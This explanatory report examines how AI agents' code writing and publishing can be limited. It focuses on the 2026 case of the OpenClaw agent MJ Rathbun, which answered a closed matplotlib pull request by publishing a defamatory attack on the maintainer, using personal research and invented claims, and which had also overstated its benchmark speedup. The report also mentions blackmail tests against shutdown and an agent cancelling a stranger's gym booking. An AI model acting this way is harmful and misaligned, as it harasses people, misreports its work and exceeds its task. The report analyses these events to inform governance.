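# Governing code writing and content publishing by autonomous AI agents

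## What it means to limit an agent's ability to write code or publish

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with access to tools, so it can take many steps towards a goal without a person choosing each one. A chatbot stops after answering a question, while an agent repairing a program reads files, runs commands, checks the results and tries again. Noam Kolt, who helped build a public database of AI agents, writes in *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that language models mainly produce content, while agents take actions.

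Writing software and publishing are actions that matter especially for people who have never dealt with the agent. Publishing, in the broad sense, covers any action that places text, code or files where people or systems outside the agent's own environment can receive them, such as posting to a blog, editing a wiki, submitting a web form or releasing a software package. Almost every legitimate job for an agent needs at least one of these abilities, so anyone who wants to prevent harm has to decide where to limit them without making the agent useless.

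### The parts of an agent

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into four components. The model is the trained program that takes in and produces text. The harness is the software around the model that holds its standing instructions and guardrails. Tools are the services the model can call on, such as a browser, a command line or an email program. The environment is where the agent runs, including the files, websites and systems it can reach. Anthropic notes that without tools, its model Claude can read an expense receipt but cannot file it.

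An agent's accounts and permissions determine what its actions can affect. An account lets an outside service recognise the agent, usually through a password or key. A permission is a technical grant of access to specific tools, accounts or network addresses.

A model by itself only emits text. When that text contains a request in an agreed format, such as to run a command or open a web address, the harness carries it out and feeds the result back as new text. Liu (2026), in the United Nations University report *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, therefore argues that capability belongs to the model and harness together. In an older result Liu cites, GPT-3.5 scored 48.1% on a set of coding tasks when used alone and 95.1% inside an iterative loop, which put it ahead of the newer GPT-4 without a loop.

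Different companies often control different parts of an agent. The developer trains the model. The operator is the person or organisation that starts the agent and gives it its goal, tools and accounts. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all rely on three families of models. For HubSpot's agent builder, OpenAI supplies the model, HubSpot supplies the surrounding software and a business customer configures the result. HubSpot cannot anticipate everything its customers will do with the software, and those customers have no way to inspect how the underlying model behaves.

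### One task, from instruction to published result

Suppose a company relies on a free software library that crashes on certain dates. An engineer tells an agent to fix the bug and send the fix to the library's maintainers.

The harness passes this instruction to the model, together with the standing rules and a list of tools. The model first outputs a short plan and a request to download the library's code. The harness checks that the agent's permissions cover the download address, fetches the code and returns a list of files. The model requests some of them, then writes a correction and a test. The harness runs both in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate the agent's actions from other systems. The test fails, the harness returns the error message to the model as text, and the model writes another version. This can repeat dozens of times without anyone outside the company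 noticing.

The agent then publishes the fix through an account on the site that hosts the library. It uploads the changed files and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that a maintainer accepts or rejects. The request includes a paragraph explaining the fix. The host and the project are the receiving platform, a general term for any site, code host, package registry or project to which an agent submits something. If the maintainer accepts the change, everyone who installs the next version gets the new code.

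In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology refers to what changes at that moment as "external state", meaning persistent changes outside the agent system. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) bases its proposal on this boundary. It would leave the agent's planning alone and impose requirements at the point where an action becomes irreversible, much as institutions set conditions on what physicians and judges do without monitoring how they deliberate. The boundary is less clear for code than for text, because a script can contact other machines while the agent is still testing it.

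### Why both abilities are general-purpose

A general-purpose ability has so many uses that knowing that someone has it reveals little about how they will use it. For example, a script that sends ten thousand requests a minute to a web server can help the server's owner measure how much traffic it can handle, or help a stranger knock it offline. The address in the script doesn't show which is happening, since the owner may have hired the stranger to run the test. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which can lead to a repair or a break-in. OpenAI prohibits "unauthorized testing", but authorisation is an agreement between people that may leave no trace in the code.

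A web form raises the same difficulty, since an agent can use it to ask about opening hours or to accuse a named person. The same accusation may serve the public if it is true or ruin somebody if it is false. In such cases the harm depends on the target of an action, the truth of a statement or the consent of the people affected, and a reader cannot check any of these from the output alone.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the general argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, published on AI Snake Oil in 2024. They wrote that phishing emails "are just regular emails". The malicious part is the linked page or the attachment, which the model never receives, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write any emails. They concluded that defences against misuse belong mainly downstream, in tools such as email scanners and lists of blocked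 addresses.

They allowed a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They had also listed intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew that example when a reader pointed out that a model cannot know who consented. They still thought that refusing to produce any nudes was worthwhile, but that refusing to write any email would be hard to justify. A ban on a whole category therefore has to be weighed against what its legitimate users would lose, which *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) calls the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. Banning agents from writing code and publishing would remove most of what makes them useful.

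*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some limits do make sense at the model level and that sweeping statements either way are unhelpful. This objection is stronger for agents. The phishing example concerns a model that writes one email and receives no other information, whereas an agent's model may see the address it is about to contact, the page containing the form, and the notes behind an accusation. Developers can train it to withhold a claim that the notes do not support. But if an operator lies about owning a server, the model may have no way to check.

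### Ability, permission and use

"Limiting what agents can do" can mean limiting their abilities, their permissions, or how they use either. The agent that repaired the library was able to write almost any program and had permission to reach one code host through one account. It used both to open a single pull request. A rule that limits one of these can leave the other two unchanged.

Developers can sometimes weaken a model's ability by filtering its training data. Anderljung and Hazell mention that OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from the training data for its image generator DALL-E 2. This method is of little use for code, because the same script may serve both harmful and useful purposes.

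Permissions are easier to adjust. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, distinguishes read-only agents from those that can also write to a system, and sandboxed agents from those that reach external services. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes policies that give finer control by specifying which actions an agent may take, under what conditions and with what inputs. The agent also need not hold real credentials. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), NVIDIA's OpenShell software gives the agent placeholders for its passwords and keys, so if the agent tries to send one to an unapproved address, only the placeholder arrives.

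These distinctions are less clear when an agent has a browser. IMDA notes that an agent with a computer and a browser can take any action a person could take with them, and many websites use the same kind of form for a search, a purchase and a public comment. Permission to browse therefore comes close to permission to publish. Permission also doesn't settle whether a particular use is acceptable, since an account that can post on a site can post false statements as well as true ones. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) makes the related point that an agent can remain fully authorised and still become unsafe over time.

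### Degrees of autonomy

How often a person intervenes is separate from what tools the agent has. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, defines autonomy as the extent to which a designer intends an agent to act without its user's involvement. An agent that runs unattended all day with only a calculator has high autonomy but can do very little. The essay sets out five levels of autonomy and illustrates each with the same agent doing the same research task, using the same model and tools.

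| Level | User's role | How the agent produces a research report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and leads the work. The agent suggests searches and summarises on request. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it and they divide the tasks. The user can take over at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does most of the work and asks for direction. The user can comment but may be unable to take over. |
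| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only for obstacles, passwords or consequential actions that need approval. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read its logs and switch it off. |

(The essay's "operator" is a user who steers the work throughout, a narrower meaning than that of whoever sets an agent running.)

Staufer and colleagues place browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Business agents are often at level 1 or 2 while a customer is designing them, then at levels 3 to 5 once an incoming email or a database change can trigger them.

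Level 4, at which a person approves each submission, seems suited to publishing if that person reviews carefully. The essay warns that disengaged users may approve actions without care, and Anthropic reports that people sometimes tune out repeated requests. Anthropic's alternative, Plan Mode, reduces the interruptions by showing the user the whole plan in advance, but a person who approves "send the fix to the maintainers" at that stage has approved a message that nobody has written yet. The essay finds the case for level 5 stronger where a closed environment keeps the consequences away from the outside world, a condition that an agent no longer meets once it publishes.

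### Five places for a limit

A limit can be built into the model, set in the agent's permissions, or imposed by the operator, the receiving platform or the law. The choice determines which party is in charge of the limit and what that party knows about the agent's actions.

At the model level, developers use training and classifiers. A classifier is a separate model that reads requests, outputs or actions and flags or blocks those it judges harmful. OpenAI uses classifiers and also trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests. Because many products share a few models, one developer's change can affect many agents at once. Developers lose much of this control with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Anderljung and Hazell recall that users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could disable its safety filter by deleting a few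 lines of code.

Permissions can hold regardless of what the model outputs if software outside the model enforces them. *Beyond Training* suggests that external controls may withstand tampering better than controls that depend on the model. Whoever builds or configures the harness has to foresee which permissions will be dangerous in combination.

The operator chooses the task, writes the instructions and decides whether anyone monitors the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and its international partners advise organisations to deploy agents incrementally, keep them to low-risk tasks and maintain human oversight. Operators usually know the purpose of a task better than anyone else, but they may be careless or malicious. IMDA also concedes that continuous oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale.

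A receiving platform can require an account, cap the number of submissions, hold them for review or refuse agents entirely, regardless of which model produced the material. But it can struggle to tell whether a submission came from an agent. Staufer and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, 21 of the 30 agents they studied had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Six looked to websites much like an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a site verify their origin. A platform may also have no relationship with the agent's developer and no way to negotiate terms.

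The law can forbid conduct, make someone pay for harm, or require limits at any of the other places where an agent can be limited. It applies to people and organisations, so applying it requires identifying one that is responsible. Kolt lists how to divide liability among users, developers and intermediaries as an open question.

### What the conventional approaches assume

Cybersecurity practice usually assumes that harm comes from people or programs entering systems they are not authorised to use. This is the reason for the principle of least privilege, under which each account gets only the access its work requires. The assumption fits prompt injection, in which an attacker takes control of an agent by hiding instructions in material the agent reads. But NIST also lists the risk that uncompromised models will threaten security, for example by pursuing goals their designers did not intend.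 Such an agent already has valid access. And a public web form hardly restricts access at all, since its owner invites submissions from everyone.

People who work on information integrity, the effort to keep public information reliable, generally assume that someone is trying to deceive an audience. Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which leaves out accidents. Against influence campaigns, they suggest making authentic-looking accounts harder to obtain, slowing the spread of posts, labelling AI-generated material and teaching people to judge what they read. These measures make sense when someone wants to mislead many people, but an agent may produce a falsehood that no person intended. If it sends that falsehood to a single office through a form, slowing the spread of posts won't help.

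Liability mostly depends on whether a person intended the harm or neglected a duty to prevent it. According to a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), disputes are likely over what an agent's "state of mind" could mean, how industry standards bear on negligence, and how far the rules for people who act on another's behalf apply to software. If an agent causes harm after its operator gave it an ordinary instruction and its developer trained it to refuse harmful requests, both can argue that they took reasonable care, and the injured person has no one else to sue.

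## The agent that published an attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a small code change to matplotlib, a free Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request because the project had reserved that task for people. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. Its operator came forward anonymously six days later. Shambaugh (2026) described the incident the day after the attack in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* and wrote three more posts as new facts emerged.

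### OpenClaw and Moltbook

Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, a free harness that people install on their own computers. According to *Agents Unleashed*, the developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as a personal agent for jobs such as managing calendars and summarising email. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* recounts that Steinberger dropped an earlier name, Clawdbot, after Anthropic asked for one less easily confused with Claude. The project kept its lobster theme, and many OpenClaw agents have crustacean names, including this one, whose account name was crabby-rathbun. A reader of Shambaugh's blog traced its profile photo to Mary Jane Rathbun, a zoologist who studied crustaceans and died in 1943.

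OpenClaw connects to messaging services, so a user can direct an agent by text message. Users can extend it with "skills", which the programmer Simon Willison describes as zip files of written instructions with optional scripts. An agent can also set timed reminders for itself and start work when one goes off, without a message from anyone.

A text file named SOUL.md describes the agent's personality. The default version includes the lines "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone" and invites the agent to revise the file as it learns. Both the user and the agent can edit it, so the agent's standing instructions may change without the user noticing.

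Moltbook, a social network for these agents, opened about two weeks before the attack. The agents post and comment there every few hours while people can watch, according to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre. Rathbun's operator later said that the agent had spent some time there early on and absorbed material from it.

### The proposed speed improvement

The change affected how matplotlib combines separate lists of numbers, such as x-coordinates and y-coordinates, into one table with a row for each point. The existing function, `np.column_stack`, writes x and y for the first point to memory, then x and y for the next. The replacement, `np.vstack().T`, copies all the x-values in one block and all the y-values in another, then returns a "view" that presents the rows as columns without moving the data again. Copying whole blocks is faster, but the two methods give the same result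 only when the lists have matching dimensions. The agent reported finding three places in the code where the swap was safe.

In the benchmark that the agent cited, the operation took 20.63 microseconds before the change and 13.18 afterwards. The running time fell by 36%, which makes the operation 57% faster, so the agent understated its result when it called this a 36% speedup. A forum commenter using the name nimble pointed out the error after going through the pull request, and noted that the agent had copied the timings from the project's description of the task. The commenter also counted four changed files where the agent had reported three. The change saves about seven microseconds each time the operation runs, but the figures don't show how much faster a whole chart would appear.

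Shambaugh had written that description, and explains in a second post, *More Things Have Happened*, that finding the improvement, measuring it and writing it up took longer than making the change would have. The project had labelled the task a "good first issue", a simple task that lets new programmers learn to contribute with help from the maintainers. It also required a person to be involved in any new code. Willison (2026), in a short commentary that shares the title *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* with a post by Shambaugh, called the potential gain "minor".

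The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and machine-dependent to be worth having, and that they would not have merged the code from anyone. A reader of Shambaugh's blog objected that a human newcomer would have wasted effort on the task too, and that rejecting the code on technical grounds would have avoided the quarrel. But the maintainers reached that technical judgement only in later discussion. When Shambaugh closed the request, the reason he gave was that the task was for human contributors.

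### The attack, the second post and the apology

*Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026) lists what the agent did next, including some of the commands it ran. The agent looked up Shambaugh's profile on GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code, and searched for the maintainer's earlier contributions. It found at least seven accepted performance improvements, including a 25% speedup, and accused Shambaugh of hypocrisy by comparing that figure with its own 36%. It then published "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story" on its blog and posted a link under the closed pull request. The first link was broken, so the agent deleted the comment and posted it again.

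The attack was about 1,100 words long. The agent wrote that its code had "threatened" Shambaugh, that Shambaugh was protecting a "little fiefdom", and that the decision came from "insecurity, plain and simple". According to Shambaugh, the agent also searched the wider internet for personal information, ignored the context of the decision and presented invented details as fact.

In *Two Hours of War*, the agent described the attack as a "counterattack" and drew the lesson that "Research is weaponizable". It planned to watch for Shambaugh's response, perhaps appeal to the other maintainers, and document future incidents in support of "AI contributor rights".

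The agent then published an apology, also dated 11 February, but left the original attack online. In Longterm Wiki's copy of the apology, *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* (2026), the agent wrote that it had "crossed a line" and that its response had been "personal and unfair". It wrote that the maintainers limited contributions because of review burden, community goals and trust, and that it should have asked for clarification. Shambaugh had made nearly the same points in a reply on the pull request, so the apology may show only that the model could restate a correction.

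### What the operator said

Shambaugh published the operator's account in the fourth post, *The Operator Came Forward*. The operator described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. Its main job was to find bugs in science-related projects, fix them and open pull requests. The operator told it to schedule its own checks for mentions and new projects. The operator also told it to blog often about its work, so that the operator could read the blog instead of receiving messages.

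The operator supervised the agent mostly through replies of five to ten words, such as "what code did you fix?" When the agent reported that someone had commented on a pull request, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before the agent published it. One line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the surrounding denials suggest that the operator left out a "not". After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator's only response, by their own account, was "you should act more professional".

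The operator also released the agent's SOUL.md. It opened by describing the agent as a "scientific programming God!" and went on to include the instructions "Have strong opinions" and "Don't stand down", along with one to support free speech. A section headed "The Only Real Rule" contained the line "Don't be an asshole", a ban on leaking private material, and the statement that everything else was "fair game". Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. Getting a model to misbehave often takes a jailbreak, a contrived prompt meant to get around its safety training, and the file contained none.

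The operator could not say when the lines about standing firm and free speech were added to the file. Spelling mistakes such as "Your a scientific programming God!" suggest that a human wrote some of it, while other passages read like AI writing. Either the operator wrote a combative personality and did not foresee the result, or the agent wrote parts of it and the operator did not notice. The file included an instruction for the agent to tell its user about any changes.

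### How far the agent acted alone

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it or prompted it in an ordinary chat session. These figures are one informed person's judgement, and some points have stronger evidence than others.

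The best evidence is the agent's public activity on GitHub, which Shambaugh analysed in his third post on the incident, *Forensics and More Fallout*, using a method suggested by a reader, Robert Lehmann. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and the attack appeared eight hours in. The agent also produced its research and long posts faster than a person could have by hand. This makes it very likely that software wrote and uploaded the text, though it doesn't rule out a person sending the agent one short message in the eighth hour.

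Most of the evidence on that question comes from the operator, who has an obvious interest in seeming uninvolved. The SOUL.md that the operator sent to Shambaugh matches one on the agent's blog, apart from a few missing lines at the end. But the operator could also post to that blog, so the match is weak confirmation. The agent wrote in a comment that its operator had told it to "work out issues with maintainers" and "not waste tokens arguing". The operator recalled only the remark about professionalism. Both said the guidance came after the attack. However, the agent also claimed to have deployed itself, and Shambaugh advised against relying much on its comment.

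There are reasons to suspect more human involvement. The operator could send messages throughout the 59 hours, kept the agent running for six days after the attack and may have wanted attention for the experiment. A reader of Shambaugh's blog suspected that a person was role-playing through the agent, because the attack differed so much in tone from its earlier posts. Shambaugh also cites an early Tsinghua University study which estimated that 54% of activity on Moltbook came from people posing as agents. A commenter on *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier's post on the case, objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt.

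The operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, "rendering internal structure unrecoverable", according to a notice quoted in Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), so outsiders now have little chance of examining it. The most likely account is still that no person asked for the attack. The agent already had a blog, regularly wrote about its work and had instructions to push back, so it could publish a hostile post without a new tool or a change of routine.

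### Why nobody could trace it or switch it off

For six days the public knew the agent only by a pseudonym. Shambaugh asked owners of OpenClaw agents to check whether Rathbun was theirs. An owner could prove it by sending Shambaugh a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would prove control of the account without revealing the owner's identity. The operator showed control by posting to the agent's blog. Shambaugh found some clues to the person's location and background but withheld them to avoid a witch hunt. GitHub and the model companies may hold registration or payment records, but a private individual cannot look these up.

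A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can close an account and end the conversation. The OpenClaw agent was difficult to shut down because its loop ran on the operator's machine, which also held the files containing its instructions and memory. The model starts each session afresh and gets the agent's identity from those files, so an operator can switch to another company's model and keep much the same agent.

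Rathbun's operator switched between models from several providers. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that this kept any single company from seeing the agent's full activity. A provider that recognised the problem could have refused further requests, but the operator could then have gone to a competitor or used an open-weight model, which needs no provider. Steinberger could not shut the agent down either, because hundreds of thousands of personal computers already held copies of the software.

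GitHub could limit the damage more than any developer could, because it hosted the agent's account, its blog and the discussion under the pull request. It could have suspended the account and taken the attack offline, but the agent would have kept running and could have opened an account elsewhere. The operator eventually shut the agent down. Shambaugh had asked for the shutdown and had also asked GitHub to keep the account visible as a public record.

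### Security, information integrity and law

The agent read public records, used its own account and published on its own site, all without breaking into any system. The operator had followed common security advice by running it on an isolated virtual machine with separate accounts, which protected the operator's personal data. That isolation could not protect Shambaugh, because the agent needed access to GitHub to do its work.

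Security measures are better suited to a later OpenClaw case. In August 2026 Willison (2026) quoted an agent that had discovered that an Australian gym's booking site did not check whether a user was allowed to cancel somebody else's reservation. The agent "tested" this on the person at the front of a waiting list, and the cancellation went through. The site's owner can prevent a repeat by adding the missing check. GitHub had no such flaw to fix in the matplotlib case, because it is designed to let account holders publish text.

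Tighter permissions would have helped in part. The operator could have kept the blog private, but the agent could still have posted its accusations in a comment on the pull request, using access it needed for its coding work. Requiring approval for every post would have been more effective, provided the operator read the drafts. But this operator had already turned down a milder form of supervision by telling the agent to respond without asking.

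Limits in the model might also have stopped the attack. Shambaugh reports that ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write such a piece when asked through their websites, but nobody has established which model wrote this one. A reader doubted that refusals would matter much, because a user would ask for an emotional response to discrimination rather than a hit piece. That request has many innocent uses, as do requests for the kind of email used in phishing, which Narayanan and Kapoor discussed. But this agent's model also had the closed pull request and the reason for closing it to judge by.

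Measures against false information suited this case poorly. The agent had mixed accurate facts, such as Shambaugh's earlier contributions, with invented details and guesses about motive. A fact-checker can correct an invented detail but cannot disprove a claim that someone is insecure. Labelling the post as AI-written would have added little, because the agent openly presented itself as an AI and based its complaint on that. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments they saw online sided with the agent, generally where people had linked directly to its blog. This estimate is an impression, not a survey result, but it suggests that many readers judged the dispute from the attack alone.

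The news site Ars Technica then published an article on the case that attributed to Shambaugh quotations an AI tool had made up. Shambaugh guessed that the tool could not open his blog, which blocks AI agents, and produced plausible quotations instead. Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh saw this as accountability working properly, because readers knew whom to blame and the publication had a reputation to protect. The agent's operator, however, could abandon its pseudonym without consequence.

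Even a strong defamation case would have had no named defendant. The operator would presumably argue that they never wanted the attack. Their conduct afterwards is harder to excuse, because by their own account the agent told them about the negative reaction and they still left it running and the post online. Shambaugh has called for rules on identifying agents, tracing their ownership and holding operators liable, and for platforms to be required to enforce them. Platforms would have to do much of the enforcement, because anyone can alter free software to leave out an identifying mark.

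### Influence operation or careless automation

In the first post, Shambaugh described the episode in security terms, as an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper". Matplotlib has about 130 million downloads a month, and much other software depends on it. Its maintainers are gatekeepers because they decide which code reaches those users. If public shaming can make a tired volunteer accept a change, an attacker could use the same tactic to get harmful code into the library.

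The attack fits part of that description. The agent named the person who had blocked its code, told readers the decision was illegitimate, and considered taking its complaint to the other maintainers. But influence operations are usually planned and often concealed, and nobody has found a plan that predated the rejection. The agent acted openly through one account and apologised the same day. The proposed code was an ordinary optimisation that Shambaugh himself had suggested, and the maintainers did not accept it.

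Shambaugh also linked the case to blackmail, citing tests in which Anthropic's models threatened to reveal an affair to avoid being shut down. Blackmail depends on a threat the victim can avert by complying, but Rathbun's agent published its accusations immediately, used public information and offered no bargain. The episode is serious because it shows that an agent can retaliate against a named person outside a laboratory, but it provides no direct evidence about extortion.

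The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* used a more modest term, "agentic cyberbullying", which fits the known facts better. A reader of Shambaugh's blog suggested that the model imitated how people respond to rejection online. Angry posts about unfair maintainers are a familiar kind of writing, and the agent's instructions favoured strong opinions. Under either reading, the agent need not have had a grievance or a strategy, but the post is just as harmful to its target.

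Shambaugh warns more broadly that one person with a hundred agents could research and defame thousands of people. That risk exists whether or not this operator intended harm. Shambaugh was also unusually well placed to respond, having already recognised the author as an AI agent, removed personal details from data brokers' sites and found several hours on the day of the attack to draft a public reply. Someone with less time or technical knowledge might first learn of such a post from an employer who had searched for their name.

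## How software projects and websites restrict contributions from agents

Matplotlib already had a rule about AI when its maintainers closed MJ Rathbun's pull request. A November 2025 copy of its *Contributing guide* allowed people to use AI as an aid if they "fully understand the proposed changes" and can explain why they are correct. The June 2026 version also prohibits "External AI tooling (e.g. bots, agents) directly interacting with the project", whether by commenting, opening pull requests or filing issues (public entries for bugs and tasks). People may still use AI to understand existing code, get ideas or translate their comments, but not to solve a problem they couldn't have solved themselves. Matplotlib asks them to disclose any AI use on the pull request form.

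A maintainer can test someone's understanding only by asking questions, and the person could paste those questions into a chatbot. The rule is still useful because it lets maintainers close an agent's pull request without first judging the code's quality. It also gives them a person to contact if the code later breaks. But it only controls what enters the project. The maintainers kept Rathbun's code out, but the agent published its attack on a blog they didn't control.

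### The cost of reviewing a contribution

Contributing to a project once took enough effort to put off people who weren't serious about it. Ashley Wolf, who directs GitHub's open source programs, writes in *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* that a pull request now takes seconds to generate, but reviewing one takes no less effort than before.

The curl project maintains a free program and library for transferring data over networks. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that every report of a security flaw occupied three or four people, perhaps for 30 minutes each and sometimes for as long as three hours. Reviewing one report could therefore take from about 90 minutes to 12 hours of work in total.

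In early July 2025, about 5% of the reports curl had received that year, or one in twenty, had turned out to describe real vulnerabilities. Assuming it takes two minutes to prompt a model and submit the result, twenty reports would take their senders 40 minutes in total and take curl at least 30 hours to review. Anyone who values one success at more than 40 minutes of their time has reason to send them, even if one real flaw does not justify 30 hours of curl's work. Even at ten minutes per report, the senders would spend less than three and a half hours.

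Curl's bug bounty made the imbalance worse by paying people who reported flaws. In posts leading up to *The pressure*, Stenberg says it paid over $100,000 in total for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. That is about $1,150 each. If every report had the same 5% chance of being confirmed, two minutes of work would earn $57 on average. A careless report had a much lower chance, but sending one took almost no effort.

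Stenberg's team received about two reports a week in the first half of 2025, then eight in a single week that July. Eight reports take at least 12 hours to review, and some members of the team might have only three hours a week for curl. Mitchell Hashimoto, who maintains the terminal program Ghostty and posts as mitchellh (2026), estimated that bad contributions had increased "10x if not more". GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* reports that merged pull requests across the site rose from about 25 million a month in January 2023 to more than 90 million by mid-2026. This counts only changes that projects accepted, so it doesn't measure the growth in bad contributions.

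### What happened when curl stopped paying for reports

Curl ended its bug bounty on 31 January 2026. It also moved its security reports from HackerOne, a vulnerability-reporting platform, to GitHub, but returned on 1 March because GitHub lacked features the team needed. By April the junk reports had stopped. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, that almost all of them involved AI, and that 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities.

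Removing the money may have driven careless senders away, but AI tools were also improving during those months. When Stenberg informally asked other maintainers, people from more than two dozen projects said they had seen the same trend, which suggests that better tools explain much of the change.

Better vulnerability reports made more work for the curl team than the earlier junk reports had. In *The pressure*, Stenberg counted more than one report a day, four to five times the rate in 2024. At 90 minutes each, seven reports a week take more than ten hours, not counting the time to fix flaws and write public warnings about them. The maintainers then refused all vulnerability reports for all of July. Stenberg wrote in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that this was possibly the project's best decision in a long while, though nobody yet knew whether attackers had benefited.

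Since 26 October, curl has told people to report flaws of low or medium severity as public issues on GitHub, where anyone can help assess them. Only reports of more serious flaws stay private. In *Scrutinize our assessments* and the posts around it, Stenberg concedes that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the lesser flaws, and says the team saw no way to avoid that. The new procedure applies equally to people and AI. Stenberg writes that how someone found a problem rarely matters to a security team, but he asks that reports open with a short paragraph written by a human, reasoning that a person who can't write one hasn't understood the flaw.

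### Limits on who can contribute

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, searched 1,000 popular GitHub projects and found rules on AI contributions in 118. Of those, 78% allow AI-assisted work and 22% discourage it. 74% require a person to be involved, and 51% require disclosure. The search relied partly on keywords and may have missed some rules, but an agent sent to a popular project will probably find no rules on AI contributions.

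Projects that have rules differ widely on agents. The maintainers of uv, a tool for managing Python packages, say, "We do not allow autonomous agents." The maintainers of OpenClaw, the software that Rathbun ran on, welcome AI pull requests as "first-class citizens". One of them told GitHub that they had to build their own bots to fight spam because the project receives so many pull requests.

NumPy's *AI Policy* is close to matplotlib's original rule. Contributors to NumPy, a Python library for numerical computing, must disclose AI use, take responsibility for their code and be able to explain it. In 2026, the developers of the game engine Godot announced a ban on autonomous agents. They also announced that newcomers, defined as people with three or fewer accepted pull requests, need permission before they submit new features or major restructuring. Maintainers can enforce the newcomer rule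 by counting accepted pull requests, without knowing who used AI.

Ghostty relies on personal trust. It tells first-time contributors to describe their proposed change in a short post and not to have an AI write it. If a maintainer replies with the command "!vouch", the contributor may submit pull requests. Software closes any from people without a vouch. Hashimoto published the system as *Vouch* (2026) so that other projects could use it. Maintainers can also "denounce" an account to block it, and projects can import each other's lists, which saves work but could spread one project's mistake to many others. A vouch records a maintainer's opinion of an account at one moment, and the owner could later let an agent use that account. The February 2026 version also automatically let through accounts registered as bots, so it mainly screened strangers using ordinary accounts.

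GitHub has built several limits into its site. Since February 2026, it has let any project turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, the people who can already change its code directly (GitHub, 2026). In June, GitHub introduced a cap on how many pull requests an outsider can have open in a project at once, though maintainers can exempt people they trust. Pull requests opened by an agent count towards its user's cap, but drafts do not. By the end of that month, projects could also let only collaborators open issues, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026). In August, GitHub began letting organisations set the pull request cap once for all their projects (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

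Someone who can have only two pull requests open under a cap has a reason to choose the best two. A cap would not have stopped Rathbun, whose trouble with matplotlib began with a single pull request. GitHub also acknowledges that a cap within each project does not stop someone from spreading pull requests across hundreds of projects, and Rathbun's operator had told the agent to look for bugs in many projects.

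Some projects no longer accept code from outsiders. Steve Ruiz, of the drawing tool tldraw, announced in *Stay away from my trash!* (2026) that the project would automatically close outside pull requests, although its own team writes code with AI. According to codenote's *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate*, the browser project Ladybird stopped taking public pull requests on 5 June, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, was among the projects that had closed to outside contributions earlier in the year.

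### How an agent can identify itself

A site that wants different rules for agents and people has to be able to tell them apart. The simplest method is to use accounts that are openly identified as automated. GitHub's terms of service allow machine accounts if a person sets them up, accepts the terms on their behalf and takes responsibility for what they do. English Wikipedia's bot policy requires operators to get approval for a bot before it edits, and normally to give it a separate account.

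To sign web requests, the company running an agent creates two linked cryptographic keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. Each time the agent contacts a site, its software uses the private key to compute a signature from parts of the request, such as the destination and the time. The site checks the signature with the public key. Without the private key, nobody can produce a valid signature or alter the signed parts unnoticed, whereas any program can copy the line of text that identifies a browser. But only the site that receives the request gets the signature. If an agent posts through GitHub, GitHub can check the signature, but a volunteer reading the pull request sees only an account name.

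In a third method, a registrar would check who the operator is and issue an identifier for the agent to attach to its actions. The registrar could keep the operator's name confidential until a court asked for it, which would have given Shambaugh a way to find Rathbun's operator without making the name public.

| Method | What it proves | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Declared account | The account holder says that software uses the account | Who the operator is, unless the platform has checked |
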